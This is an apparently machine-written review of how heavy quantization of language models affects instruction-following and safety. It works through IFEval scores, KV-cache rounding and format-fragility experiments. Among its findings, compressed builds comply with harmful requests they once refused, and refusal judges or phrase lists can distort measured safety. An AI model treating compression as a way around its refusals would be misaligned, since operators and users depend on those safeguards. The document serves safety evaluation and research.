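# Loss of instruction-following as a cause of safety failure in heavily quantized language models

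## What quantization changes and what obeying an instruction requires

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, less precisely. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights and normally stores each one in 16 bits. A quantized copy uses 8, 4, 3 or even 2 bits per weight, which lets it run on a laptop or a phone. Copies at 4 bits usually score close to the 16-bit original on standard tests, but heavily quantized copies, at about 3 bits or fewer, often do not. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every model with a broad audience now runs in quantized form, and that developers rarely repeat their safety tests on the compressed copy.

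Suppose the operator of an online forum instructs a language model to screen messages by answering with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The 16-bit model does so. To save money, the operator replaces it with a 2-bit copy, which answers the next message with a paragraph about the importance of respectful discussion. The result depends on the program that reads the answer. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) scored any reply containing the word "unsafe" as a detection and every other reply as safe. Under that rule, the paragraph would let the message through, and the reply "I see nothing unsafe here" would block it.

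The forum is hypothetical, but its components have real counterparts. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a moderation model pruned and quantized to run on phones. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a 2-bit model lost accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, mostly because it gave invalid outputs, meaning replies in which the scoring program could not find a permitted answer. Such a reply might contain the right answer in the wrong form (a format failure), a wrong answer (a content failure), or gibberish. The rate of invalid outputs does not distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what rounding does to a model and where its ability to follow instructions comes from.

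### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer works through the weights in small groups. For each group it stores one fairly precise number, the step or scale Δ, and for each weight a small whole number, the count of steps from zero. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here N is the number of bits per weight and max|w| is the largest absolute value of any weight in the group. Four bits allow sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7, while two bits allow four, from −2 to 1.

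If a group's four weights are −0.80, 0.31, 0.14 and −0.06, the largest absolute value is 0.80. The step is then 0.80 / 8 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.80 / 2 = 0.40 at 2 bits.

| Weight | Steps at 4 bits | Restored | Error | Steps at 2 bits | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 | −2 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.09 |
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
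| −0.06 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 |

At 2 bits, the two smallest weights round to zero and 0.31 grows by nearly 30 percent. If the first weight were −3.20 and the other three stayed the same, the 4-bit step would rise to 0.40, and those three would round to 0.40, 0 and 0, the same values they had at 2 bits before. Making one weight four times larger therefore removes two bits of precision from the others. At 2 bits, the step would be 1.60 and all three would round to zero.

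Small groups limit this damage, because a large weight coarsens the grid only for its own group. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The standard group in these formats holds 32 weights. Kurt also gives the usual approximation that removing one bit multiplies the variance of the rounding error by about four, so going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies it by about sixteen.

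The scales take up space too, and llama.cpp leaves some parts of a model at higher precision, so a format's name understates how many bits it uses per weight. According to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, the nominally 2-bit format Q2_K averages 3.16 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and the 4-bit format Q4_K_M averages 4.89 (Kurt gives about 4.5). The model shrinks from 14.96 GiB to 2.95 GiB in Q2_K and 4.58 GiB in Q4_K_M.

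Four methods account for most of the copies in the studies of this subject:

- Round-to-nearest applies the rule above to each weight and does nothing more.
- GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts those still unrounded, so that the layer's output on some sample text stays close to what it was.
- AWQ looks for the roughly 1% of weight channels that multiply the largest inputs and scales them up before rounding, which makes their relative error smaller.
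- The k-quants of llama.cpp, Q2_K and Q4_K_M among them, divide the weights into blocks of 256 and each block into smaller groups with scales of their own.

The choice of method matters as much as the number of bits. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a reference text less well. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B, an older open model with a perplexity of 10.86, to 3 bits. Round-to-nearest raised its perplexity to 23.54, while AWQ raised it to only 11.39. It therefore makes sense to call each quantized copy, with its own method, bit width and settings, a build. Even with the best method, 3 bits carries some risk. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a study of models that reason at length before answering, rated 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights "risky", meaning a drop of 3% or more.

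### Rounding the weights and rounding the cache

An operator can also leave the weights at 16 bits and round the model's KV cache instead. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes and stores two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. To write the next token, it compares its current state with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match. This is how all the earlier text, including the operator's instructions, can influence what the model writes. Operators want to compress the cache because it fills most of the memory on long texts.

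*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) describes how a few channels with very wide ranges determine the quantization step size for a whole layer, so channels with narrower ranges span only a few steps and lose their signal.

Rounding the weights affects everything the model computes, while rounding the cache affects only the model's stored record of the text so far. If a model follows instructions less reliably when only the cache is rounded, the cause cannot be knowledge missing from the weights, because the weights are unchanged.

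Cache rounding also shows a weakness of perplexity as a check. When Xu and colleagues stored Mistral-7B's cache at 4 bits, its perplexity rose by 3%, a change few operators would notice, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused.

### Where obedience comes from

Every chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the Transformers software library, explains. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on conversations in which every message has the role of system, user or assistant. A chat template turns the messages into one long sequence and inserts special markers where turns begin or end. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they were fine-tuned from the same base model, and either would perform drastically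 worse with the wrong ones. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and usually comes first. In one of Hugging Face's examples, it is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and Zephyr answers in that style that a human can't eat any. No separate mechanism enforces the style. The instruction is text earlier in the sequence, and it affects the reply only to the extent that the model attends to it and training has made obedient continuations more likely than the alternatives.

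Giving a one-word answer is difficult for a general chat model, which has to produce the label and then stop, despite a strong tendency to write helpful paragraphs. It is easier for purpose-built moderation models, because fine-tuning has made "safe" or "unsafe" their ordinary reply. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* warns that standard Llama models may explain or hedge when asked the same question. That tendency does not depend on quantization, so a paragraph from a 2-bit build is little evidence that quantization caused the failure until one has checked how the original model responds to the same prompt.

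A chat model's refusals can come from its training or from an operator's instructions. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, either by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, or by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. A model trained this way will decline to explain how to make nerve gas even when the system prompt is empty. In contrast, a pharmacy's assistant may decline to discuss doses because the operator wrote a rule against it. If the operator deletes that rule, the assistant should stop refusing.

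Moderation models combine trained behavior with instructions in the prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents a model that is trained to classify but reads the list of forbidden categories from its prompt, so an operator can change the policy without retraining. In *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, GPT-OSS-Safeguard received a written policy covering six kinds of financial risk and had to return a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE along with the rules violated.

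### The hypothesis and four rivals

The hypothesis is that rounding error disturbs the model's computation and so weakens the influence of the prompt's instructions on the reply. The reply would then be unsafe if it broke the operator's prohibition, or unusable if it lacked the required format.

If that is right, a quantized model that fails at safety should also fail at harmless instructions, such as a word limit or a request to answer in French. Written prohibitions should fail before trained refusals do. Replies that break the required format should often still contain the right content, and allowing a looser format should recover it. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found something similar after damaging eight models in seven ways, including GPTQ. One format required the models to write a short answer twice.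 At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors broke this template, and 79% of those replies still contained the right answer. The study did not test safety, but it shows that a model can fail to follow a format while still knowing the answer.

Lost knowledge is the obvious rival explanation. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that on PopQA, a test of factual recall, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got wrong 22.3% of the questions that the original had answered correctly. A moderation build with this kind of damage would still write one word, but the word would be wrong, so relaxing the format would not help. Its errors should also be concentrated in unusual material, since Wang and Bagci found that damaged models lose facts with rare answers first. For example, it might miss the street name of an obscure drug but still recognise a plain threat.

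Others suspect that rounding harms refusal in particular. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, draws on earlier work to argue that rounding degrades the small set of internal dimensions a model uses to separate harmful requests from benign ones, and that it disproportionately damages the layers responsible for safety. Work tracing refusal to a single internal direction makes this somewhat more plausible. If so, a quantized build should still keep to word limits and answer in French when asked, but comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a system prompt. A build used for moderation would still produce valid labels but mark too many dangerous messages "safe".

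Some quantized models are simply broken. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made two copies of Qwen2.5-3B at the same 4.5 bits per weight and measured the probability each assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. With AWQ, the log-probability fell by 0.08 nats per token, a small drop. With GPTQ, it fell by 9.3, which makes each token about eleven thousand times less likely on average, and Kaya left that copy out of the analysis. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports a similar collapse on a set of harmful prompts. SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights, raised the share of Gemma-7B-Instruct's replies marked "invalid" from 0.2% to 99.8%, while under AWQ and GPTQ the share stayed at 0.2% or below.

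If quantization has made a model generally incoherent, its knowledge, form and refusal should fail together, and its perplexity should reveal the failure. Such a model will do badly on any test of instruction-following because it can hardly write, so a poor result shouldn't count as evidence that loss of instruction-following caused the safety failure.

The remaining alternative explanation is faulty measurement. Few safety studies have people read every reply. They rely on lists of refusal phrases or on a judge, a language model that labels another model's replies. Judges make mistakes. When Kaya's experiment started Qwen2.5-3B's replies with a few compliant words, the judge labeled 21.1% of them harmful, while Kaya's own reading put the figure at 38.3%. The effect of such errors on a comparison depends on whether they are the same for the original model and the quantized build. Abbas, Zia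 and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the measured change as the true change plus the change in measurement error. A judge or phrase list can create a false difference, or reverse the sign of a real one, if its error rates change with numerical precision. If those rates stay the same and it does better than chance, it can shrink a real difference but cannot create or reverse one.

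Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after quantization. A list of phrases used to detect refusals catches 90% of the original model's refusals but only 75% of the quantized model's, because the quantized model words them differently. With no false alarms, the measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 60%, although the true rate is unchanged. A difference produced this way should shrink, vanish or change sign when a different judge, or a person, labels the same replies. The forum's program has the same defect, since it counts wordiness as leniency.

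Counting changed answers is unreliable for a related reason. The judge labelled replies from Kaya's 8-bit builds differently from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, even though the models' likelihoods barely differed. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly. Kaya therefore compares rates over the same prompts and reports the 8-bit result beside every 4-bit one.

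## Instruction-following scores at each precision

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a common test of whether a model follows the instructions in its prompt. It has 541 prompts, each containing one or more instructions of 25 types that a short program can check. The model may have to stay under a word limit, reply entirely in a given language, avoid certain words, use no commas or return valid JSON. The type closest to the forum's "safe" or "unsafe" requires the model to answer with one of several listed options.

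The program checks the form of a reply but not its content. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words, and a short reply would pass even if it named the wrong man or was gibberish. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, uses its own version of the test, which gives zero to any reply that is incoherent, repetitive or in the wrong language. The original IFEval has no such rule, so its scores can be too high for a model that has broken down.

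Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the reply fails because of the extra asterisks. Loose scoring also checks versions of the reply with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and the reply passes if any version passes. A reply can therefore pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:". But some replies that break the instruction also pass, such as one that meets its word limit only after a line is removed. Under either rule, researchers can report the share of instructions followed or the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%.

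### Thirteen builds of one model

Kurt ran IFEval on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 13 builds of it in llama.cpp formats. The IFEval column below gives the average of IFEval's four scores. The bits column gives the average number of bits per weight, calculated from each file's size.

| Format | Bits per weight | IFEval | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16 | 78.93 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 78.79 | 7.33 |
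| Q6_K | 6.6 | 77.63 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 78.67 | 7.40 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.6 | 79.50 | 7.43 |
| Q5_1 | 6.0 | 79.79 | 7.43 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 80.14 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 79.06 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 80.26 | 7.62 |
| Q4_1 | 5.1 | 78.45 | 7.72 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 77.46 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 79.14 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 77.19 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 73.89 | 8.96 |

Only Q3_K_S is clearly worse than the original, losing 5.7 points under strict scoring on the share of prompts fully followed. The standard error on that share is about 1.9 points for each build, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 5 points between two builds. The other differences, including the apparent improvement at Q4_K_S, are too small to interpret. The nominally 3-bit files average between 3.6 and 4.3 bits, and Kurt tested nothing smaller, so the table stops just short of heavy quantization.

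Q3_K_S lost 5.9 points even under loose scoring, so stray asterisks and chatty opening lines do not explain its additional failures. Its other abilities declined too. The build's IFEval average fell by 6.4% of its original value and its MMLU score by 6.6%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 12%.

GSM8K shows the effect on format more directly, because Kurt scored it in two ways. Flexible extraction finds the final number in the model's text, while strict matching also requires the expected answer format. Q4_K_M scored 77.4% under flexible extraction, almost the same as the original's 77.6%, but only 14.5% under strict matching, compared with the original's 24.6%. Q3_K_M scored 73.2% under flexible extraction and 9.9% under strict matching. Both builds usually found the answer but gave it in the required format less often than the original did.

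That seems to fit the hypothesis, but the other formats' scores don't. Q5_0 rose to 37.7% under strict matching, and Q3_K_S, the most damaged build, scored 22.1%, close to the original. If rounding steadily weakened instruction-following, Q3_K_S should have done worst. It seems more likely that rounding slightly changes how each build ends its solutions, especially since the original followed the format only a quarter of the time. Such a change could still break a program that depends on an exact answer format, even at 5 bits.

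### Quantization compared with pruning and distillation

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared quantization with pruning, which deletes weights, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction-following decline. They measured instruction-following with IFBench instead of IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit a small set of familiar constraints, and introduced IFBench to test models on constraints new to them.

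The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's, with the range across methods.

| Model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Quantization | 97–100 | 81–88 | 89–100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 61–86 | 30–48 | 44–88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 92–95 | 47–61 | 45–49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Quantization | 99–100 | 95–99 | 91–100 |
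| Qwen-2.5-7B | Pruning | 83–93 | 47–79 | 69–84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Distillation | 92 | 57 | 91 |

The large losses in instruction-following come from pruning and distillation. Among the quantized models, AWQ at 4 bits matched the original's IFBench score exactly on both models, and GPTQ at 4 bits kept 89% of the score on Llama and 91% on Qwen. IFBench has only 300 prompts, and the original models pass fewer than a third of them. Llama's 11% loss under GPTQ is nine prompts (76 passed instead of 85), and the 95% interval for its retained score runs from 66% to 113%. Von Rad and colleagues' general conclusion about instruction-following is therefore weak evidence about quantization, and it is no evidence about heavy quantization because they tested no build below 4 bits.

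Their safety results fit the hypothesis less well. They combined resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal into one score. A Llama model pruned with the Wanda method kept only 44% of its instruction-following but 96% of its safety score, while the GPTQ build kept 89% and 84%. Across 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. If failure to follow instructions were the main cause of unsafe behaviour, the pruned model should have been much less safe than the GPTQ build. The comparison is rough because the automatic classifier agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of the jailbreak replies checked.

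### Whether size protects

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that quantized models often struggle with instruction-following. They report an IFEval score of 50.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits, while Kurt reports 78.9. Kurt's lowest of the four IFEval scores was 73.8, so the choice of score can't explain most of the gap. The gap probably comes from differences in set-up, which is why IFEval scores are only comparable within a study.

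| Model | Original | Change, GPTQ at 4 bits | Change, AWQ at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.6 | −16.0 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | −2.1 and −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5 | −2.2 and −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.2 | −3.3 | −28.7 |

Where the table lists two GPTQ figures, they come from different implementations of the method. The 8B model lost more than twice as many points with one as with the other.

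The 1B model's score dropped sharply at 4 bits, but from 3B upwards the GPTQ losses don't rise or fall steadily with size. Greater size seems to prevent the collapse seen in very small models but to help little beyond that.

If it is real, the 405B model's loss under AWQ would be the best example of instruction-following failing while other abilities hold up. Lee and colleagues did not measure the 16-bit 405B model themselves because of the running time, but the AWQ build can be compared with a GPTQ build at the same 4 bits. The GPTQ build scored 72.9 on IFEval and the AWQ build scored 47.5, while their MMLU scores differed by less than 0.1 points. The 8-bit SmoothQuant build showed roughly the reverse pattern, scoring 70.3 on IFEval but only 18.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the GPTQ build scored 59.1.

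These may be separate failures of two abilities, or two faulty runs. The 70B results give some reason to suspect faulty runs. A GPTQ build at 8 bits lost 8.8 points on IFEval, while a 4-bit build made with the same software lost 2.8. By the usual approximation, the variance of the rounding error is about 256 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so rounding alone is an implausible cause of the larger loss at 8 bits. Without the replies, it is impossible to tell whether the 405B AWQ build did not follow its instructions or, for example, failed to stop writing.

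Lee and colleagues also compare large quantized models with smaller originals. A 4-bit Llama-2-13B beats the 16-bit Llama-2-7B on most benchmarks but scores lower on IFEval, 33.4 to 35.3. The 13B original scored only 37.5, about two points above the 7B, so a loss of about four points was enough to reverse the order. The reversal does not by itself show that quantization especially weakens instruction-following.

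### Three bits and two

*LFQ* (2026) gives the clearest 3-bit result for IFEval, because it averages eight runs per prompt, which reduces sampling noise. With FlexRound, a method that learns how to round the weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.8 on IFEval at 16 bits, 69.6 at 4 bits and 68.3 at 3 bits. Its MMLU score fell from 73.5 at 16 bits to 70.1 at 3 bits. Both declines are mild, at 2.5 points for IFEval and 3.4 for MMLU, and there is no sign that instruction-following degrades before knowledge.

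At 2 bits, scores depend largely on the quantization method. Scalar methods, such as round-to-nearest and GPTQ, round each weight individually to a value on a grid it shares with other weights. Vector methods round a group of weights together to the nearest entry in a shared codebook. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found that models quantized to 2 bits with scalar methods and no retraining scored about 29% on question-answering, the level expected from guessing. Models quantized with vector methods and then briefly retrained scored 63–68%, compared with 71–73% for the original models.

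In two of the three main models, vector quantization reduced accuracy more on tasks that required generated text than on question answering. All three kept about 90% of their question-answering accuracy, but on the generation tasks Phi-4-mini kept only 51% and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62%. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept all of its accuracy on those tasks. The drops could reflect broken formats, but they could equally reflect worse reasoning or code.

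*E8-QAT* (Lei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports IFEval scores for a recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 2 bits. The table shows three of the paper's ten builds. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the common-sense column averages four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Build | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.4 | 81.4 | 73.9 |
| Round-to-nearest | 77.8 | 20.4 | 69.6 |
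| GPTQ | 78.2 | 20.4 | 70.5 |
| E8-QAT | 83.0 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Even with plain rounding, the 2-bit model kept 91% of its IFEval score while losing three quarters of its programming score. This is evidence against the idea that instruction-following degrades first. E8-QAT, the paper's own method, continues training while the weights are quantized. It recovered nearly all of the loss, though all ten 2-bit builds scored below the original on IFEval. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Round-to-nearest at 2 bits cut its common-sense average from 72.5 to 38.9, and a model that degraded would fail almost any test.

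The bit width at which instruction-following fails therefore varies. At 4 bits, most models with 3B or more parameters lose 0 to about 5 points on IFEval. At around 3 bits, models quantized with ordinary methods lose roughly 2 to 5 points in these studies. At 2 bits, results range from a small loss to complete collapse, depending on the method and the model.

### Whether perplexity predicts the loss

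In Kurt's comparison, Q3_K_S had the largest rise in perplexity, 22%, and was the only build with a clear IFEval loss. For the other builds, perplexity was a poor guide to IFEval scores. Q4_K_S had the highest IFEval score of all, despite having higher perplexity than any of the 5-bit builds. Three 5-bit builds with the same perplexity, 7.43, had IFEval scores spanning only 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. They are therefore weak evidence for Kurt's claim that builds with the same perplexity can differ markedly in following instructions. They are better evidence of a difference on GSM8K, where their scores span 3.4 points.

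*LFQ* offers a slightly stronger case. Its technique changes how the last block of the network is quantized, and at 4 bits it raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 69.6 to 71.4 while perplexity moved only from 7.23 to 7.21. For Llama-3.1-8B, von Rad and colleagues found that AWQ raised perplexity more than GPTQ did but still scored better on IFBench, by only nine prompts. A large rise in perplexity is a good reason to distrust a build, but a small rise is only weak evidence that the build is sound, as Mistral-7B's harmful replies with a compressed cache showed.

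### Why a larger drop does not mean a more fragile ability

The losses on IFEval and MMLU don't reliably show which ability is more fragile, because the two benchmarks convert damage into lost points differently. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. After subtracting those 25 points from the scores, Q3_K_S's loss on MMLU rises from 6.6% to 11%, well above its 6.4% loss on IFEval. Models can also earn points by luck on IFEval, for example when a reply happens to avoid commas, but how many is unknown.

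The two tests also differ in what the model has to do. For multiple-choice questions, von Rad and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it never had to write one. A model that no longer followed format instructions could still score perfectly. The 2-bit model in *Attestable Audits* lost much of its MMLU accuracy to invalid outputs, which cannot occur with this scoring method.

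On IFEval, missing one instruction can fail the whole prompt. If a model follows each of a prompt's three instructions 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all three 86% of the time. If quantization lowers the rate for each instruction to 90%, the figure drops to 73%. The loss is 13 points per prompt but only 5 points per instruction because the model must follow all three instructions to pass.

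IFBench also measures instruction-following less precisely than MMLU measures knowledge. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) gives 95% intervals of ±0.8 points for MMLU and ±5.6 for IFBench on the same builds of LFM2.5-8B-A1B. With these intervals, a 2-point drop would be noticeable on MMLU but not on IFBench.

A fair comparison of the two abilities needs experiments that keep the question fixed and change only the required answer format.

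## Experiments that separate knowing an answer from giving it in the required form

Wang and Bagci kept each question fixed and changed only the last instruction in the prompt, which told the model how to answer. They tested eight instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 16 tasks of 300 questions each. Some tasks were as simple as adding two-digit numbers or naming a capital city, and others came from benchmarks such as MMLU. The models answered every question in four formats:

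- Choosing: the model writes nothing, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the candidate answers.
- Bare answer: the model writes the answer alone, for example *Paris*.
- JSON: the model puts the answer in a small data structure, {"answer": "Paris"}.
- Writing twice: the model writes the answer two times with a comma between, *Paris, Paris*.

In the last two formats, a reply counted as correct only if it matched the template exactly and gave the right answer. The scoring program also recorded whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so Wang and Bagci could count format failures and content failures separately.

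They damaged each model in seven ways and at several strengths. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing whole layers. The other three were real compression methods, GPTQ at 4 bits down to 2 and the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT. The random damage serves as a comparison. If a format fails early under noise as well as under GPTQ, its weakness is not specific to quantization.

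### Fragility exponents

Wang and Bagci first remove the points that a model could earn by guessing. If the original's accuracy is a(0), the damaged model's accuracy is a(d) and guessing earns κ, the share of the ability that remains is

c = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ)

They then fit a decay curve to these shares:

c ≈ exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task and format in a given damaged model. The fragility exponent n is specific to one task in one format. It stays the same as the damage grows, and a larger n means the ability fails sooner.

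Suppose that naming capitals has an exponent of 1 when the model chooses among four candidates and 6.5 when it writes the answer twice. The original model chooses correctly 85% of the time and writes the answer twice correctly 80% of the time. At a damage strength of 0.2, the model keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its ability to choose and exp(−1.3), or 27%, of its ability to write the answer twice. Guessing gets 25% of the answers right when choosing and none when writing, so accuracy falls to 25 + 0.82 × 60 = 74% on the first test and 0.27 × 80 = 22% on the second. The same build would look mildly damaged on the first test and ruined on the second, even though the questions are the same.

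Wang and Bagci found the ratio of 6.5 under compression. The table gives each format's median exponent relative to choosing.

| Format | Compression | Random damage | Random damage, accepting any reply that contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare answer | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| JSON | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| Writing twice | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.93 |

The curve fits reasonably well, explaining 70% to 93% of the variance under the compression methods. The formats also failed in much the same order under compression and random damage, so damage other than quantization can break templates too.

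### How much of the loss comes from the template

The last column shows that most of the extra fragility of writing twice comes from the template. When Wang and Bagci accepted any reply that contained the right answer, the exponent for writing twice fell from 8.3 to 1.93. It stayed above 1, so the damage also reduced the number of right answers. The looser rule probably understates this reduction, because for many tasks it accepts the right answer anywhere in the reply, even next to a wrong one.

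A second comparison controls for the model's knowledge more directly. When a damaged model got a question wrong in the write-twice format, it still gave the right bare answer 69% of the time. In those cases, the model could produce the answer but failed to fit it into the template. When it got the bare answer wrong, it gave the right answer in the write-twice format only 1% to 4% of the time.

In the same analysis, 83% of write-twice errors broke the template and 79% still contained the right answer. These figures are for "intermediate damage", and the paper does not specify which of the seven kinds of damage that was, so they are not a measurement of quantization. Wang and Bagci also label the analysis exploratory, meaning they did not specify it in advance.

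The paper also puts 54% of the write-twice errors in a category called "template kept with wrong parts". This is consistent with the 83% only if many replies in that category also count as breaking the template. *Paris, Lyon* would be an example, since it keeps the comma but does not repeat the answer. That reply contains a wrong answer as well as the right one, so it is a poor example of a model knowing the answer and failing only at the format.

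Better evidence about quantization comes from scoring the same replies both with and without the format requirement. Near the point where a model had lost half its score, the strict score fell 2.0 to 2.3 times as much as the content score when the model had to write its answer twice, under GPTQ and both pruning methods. The ratio was 1.0 to 1.8 for JSON, and the two losses were equal for bare answers. Quantization therefore breaks templates before it removes the answers, but how much depends heavily on the template.

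Wang and Bagci could not explain why writing an answer twice is more fragile than JSON, which has more symbols to get exactly right. They tested four explanations based on how confident the original model was in the text it had to write, but none distinguished the two formats. Part of the reason may be that writing the answer twice was already hard for the original model. In an early trial, the original Mistral-7B got only 25% of simple additions right when it had to write the sum twice.

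The forum's one-word label is closest to the bare-answer format, in which only 0.2% of errors were failures to follow the template. A damaged model usually gave a wrong answer in the right form, and on yes-or-no questions it drifted towards the more common of the two answers. If a moderation build did the same, it would return valid labels but give one of them too often. The 0.2% figure is low partly because the scoring was lenient. Several models added an explanation after a blank line, so Wang and Bagci judged only the first line that contained text. The forum's program searches the whole reply for "unsafe", so an explanation could change its verdict.

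### Function calls and longer tasks

Function calling is a more practical test of form. The model has to write a request, usually in JSON, that names a function and its arguments so that a program can run it. Wang and Bagci damaged four models and found that 68.4% of the resulting errors were format failures. Of those format failures, 77.4% named the right function with the right arguments, so roughly half of the new errors (0.684 × 0.774 = 53%) were correct calls that a strict program would reject. The task was 2.3 times as fragile under strict scoring as when only the content was scored. Wang and Bagci had predicted this result, which makes it stronger evidence than the write-twice percentages. However, they tested only noise and Wanda pruning, so it is unknown whether GPTQ has the same effect on function calls.

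*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) shows such a failure, again from pruning. It tests models built from many sub-networks, called experts, and compresses them by deleting some of these experts. An English prompt asked for a description of a web domain in another language, beginning with that language's version of "This domain is". Compressed copies of Qwen3-30B increasingly left the opening in English and then continued correctly, as in "This dominio es...". The judge rejected these replies. Replies that kept to the requested language passed 94.4% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the uncompressed model.

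Longer tasks did not follow the pattern for short answers. Wang and Bagci tested four longer tasks (mathematics with written reasoning, programming, IFEval and function calling) under noise and Wanda pruning. They had predicted that at least 75% of the task-model pairs would keep roughly the same place in the order of failure under both types of damage. Only 10 of 16 did, so the researchers limit their claims to short answers.

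IFEval was one of the steadier tasks. In all four models and under both kinds of damage, it stayed between the 9th and 24th percentile of fragility, where 0 is the most robust, so at least three quarters of the short-answer measures failed sooner. This agrees with the mild IFEval losses that other researchers found at 3 and 4 bits, and it is some evidence against the hypothesis. The term "instruction-following" covers both writing an answer twice, which fails very early, and keeping to a word limit or avoiding commas, which survives a good deal of damage. Chance passes on IFEval are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

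### The order of failure under GPTQ

Different models lost their abilities in nearly the same order when pruned, but not when quantized with GPTQ. The median correlation between models in how early each task failed was 0.924 for Wanda pruning, 0.927 for SparseGPT pruning and 0.095 for GPTQ. Within a single model, the order under GPTQ still resembled the order under random damage, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.90.

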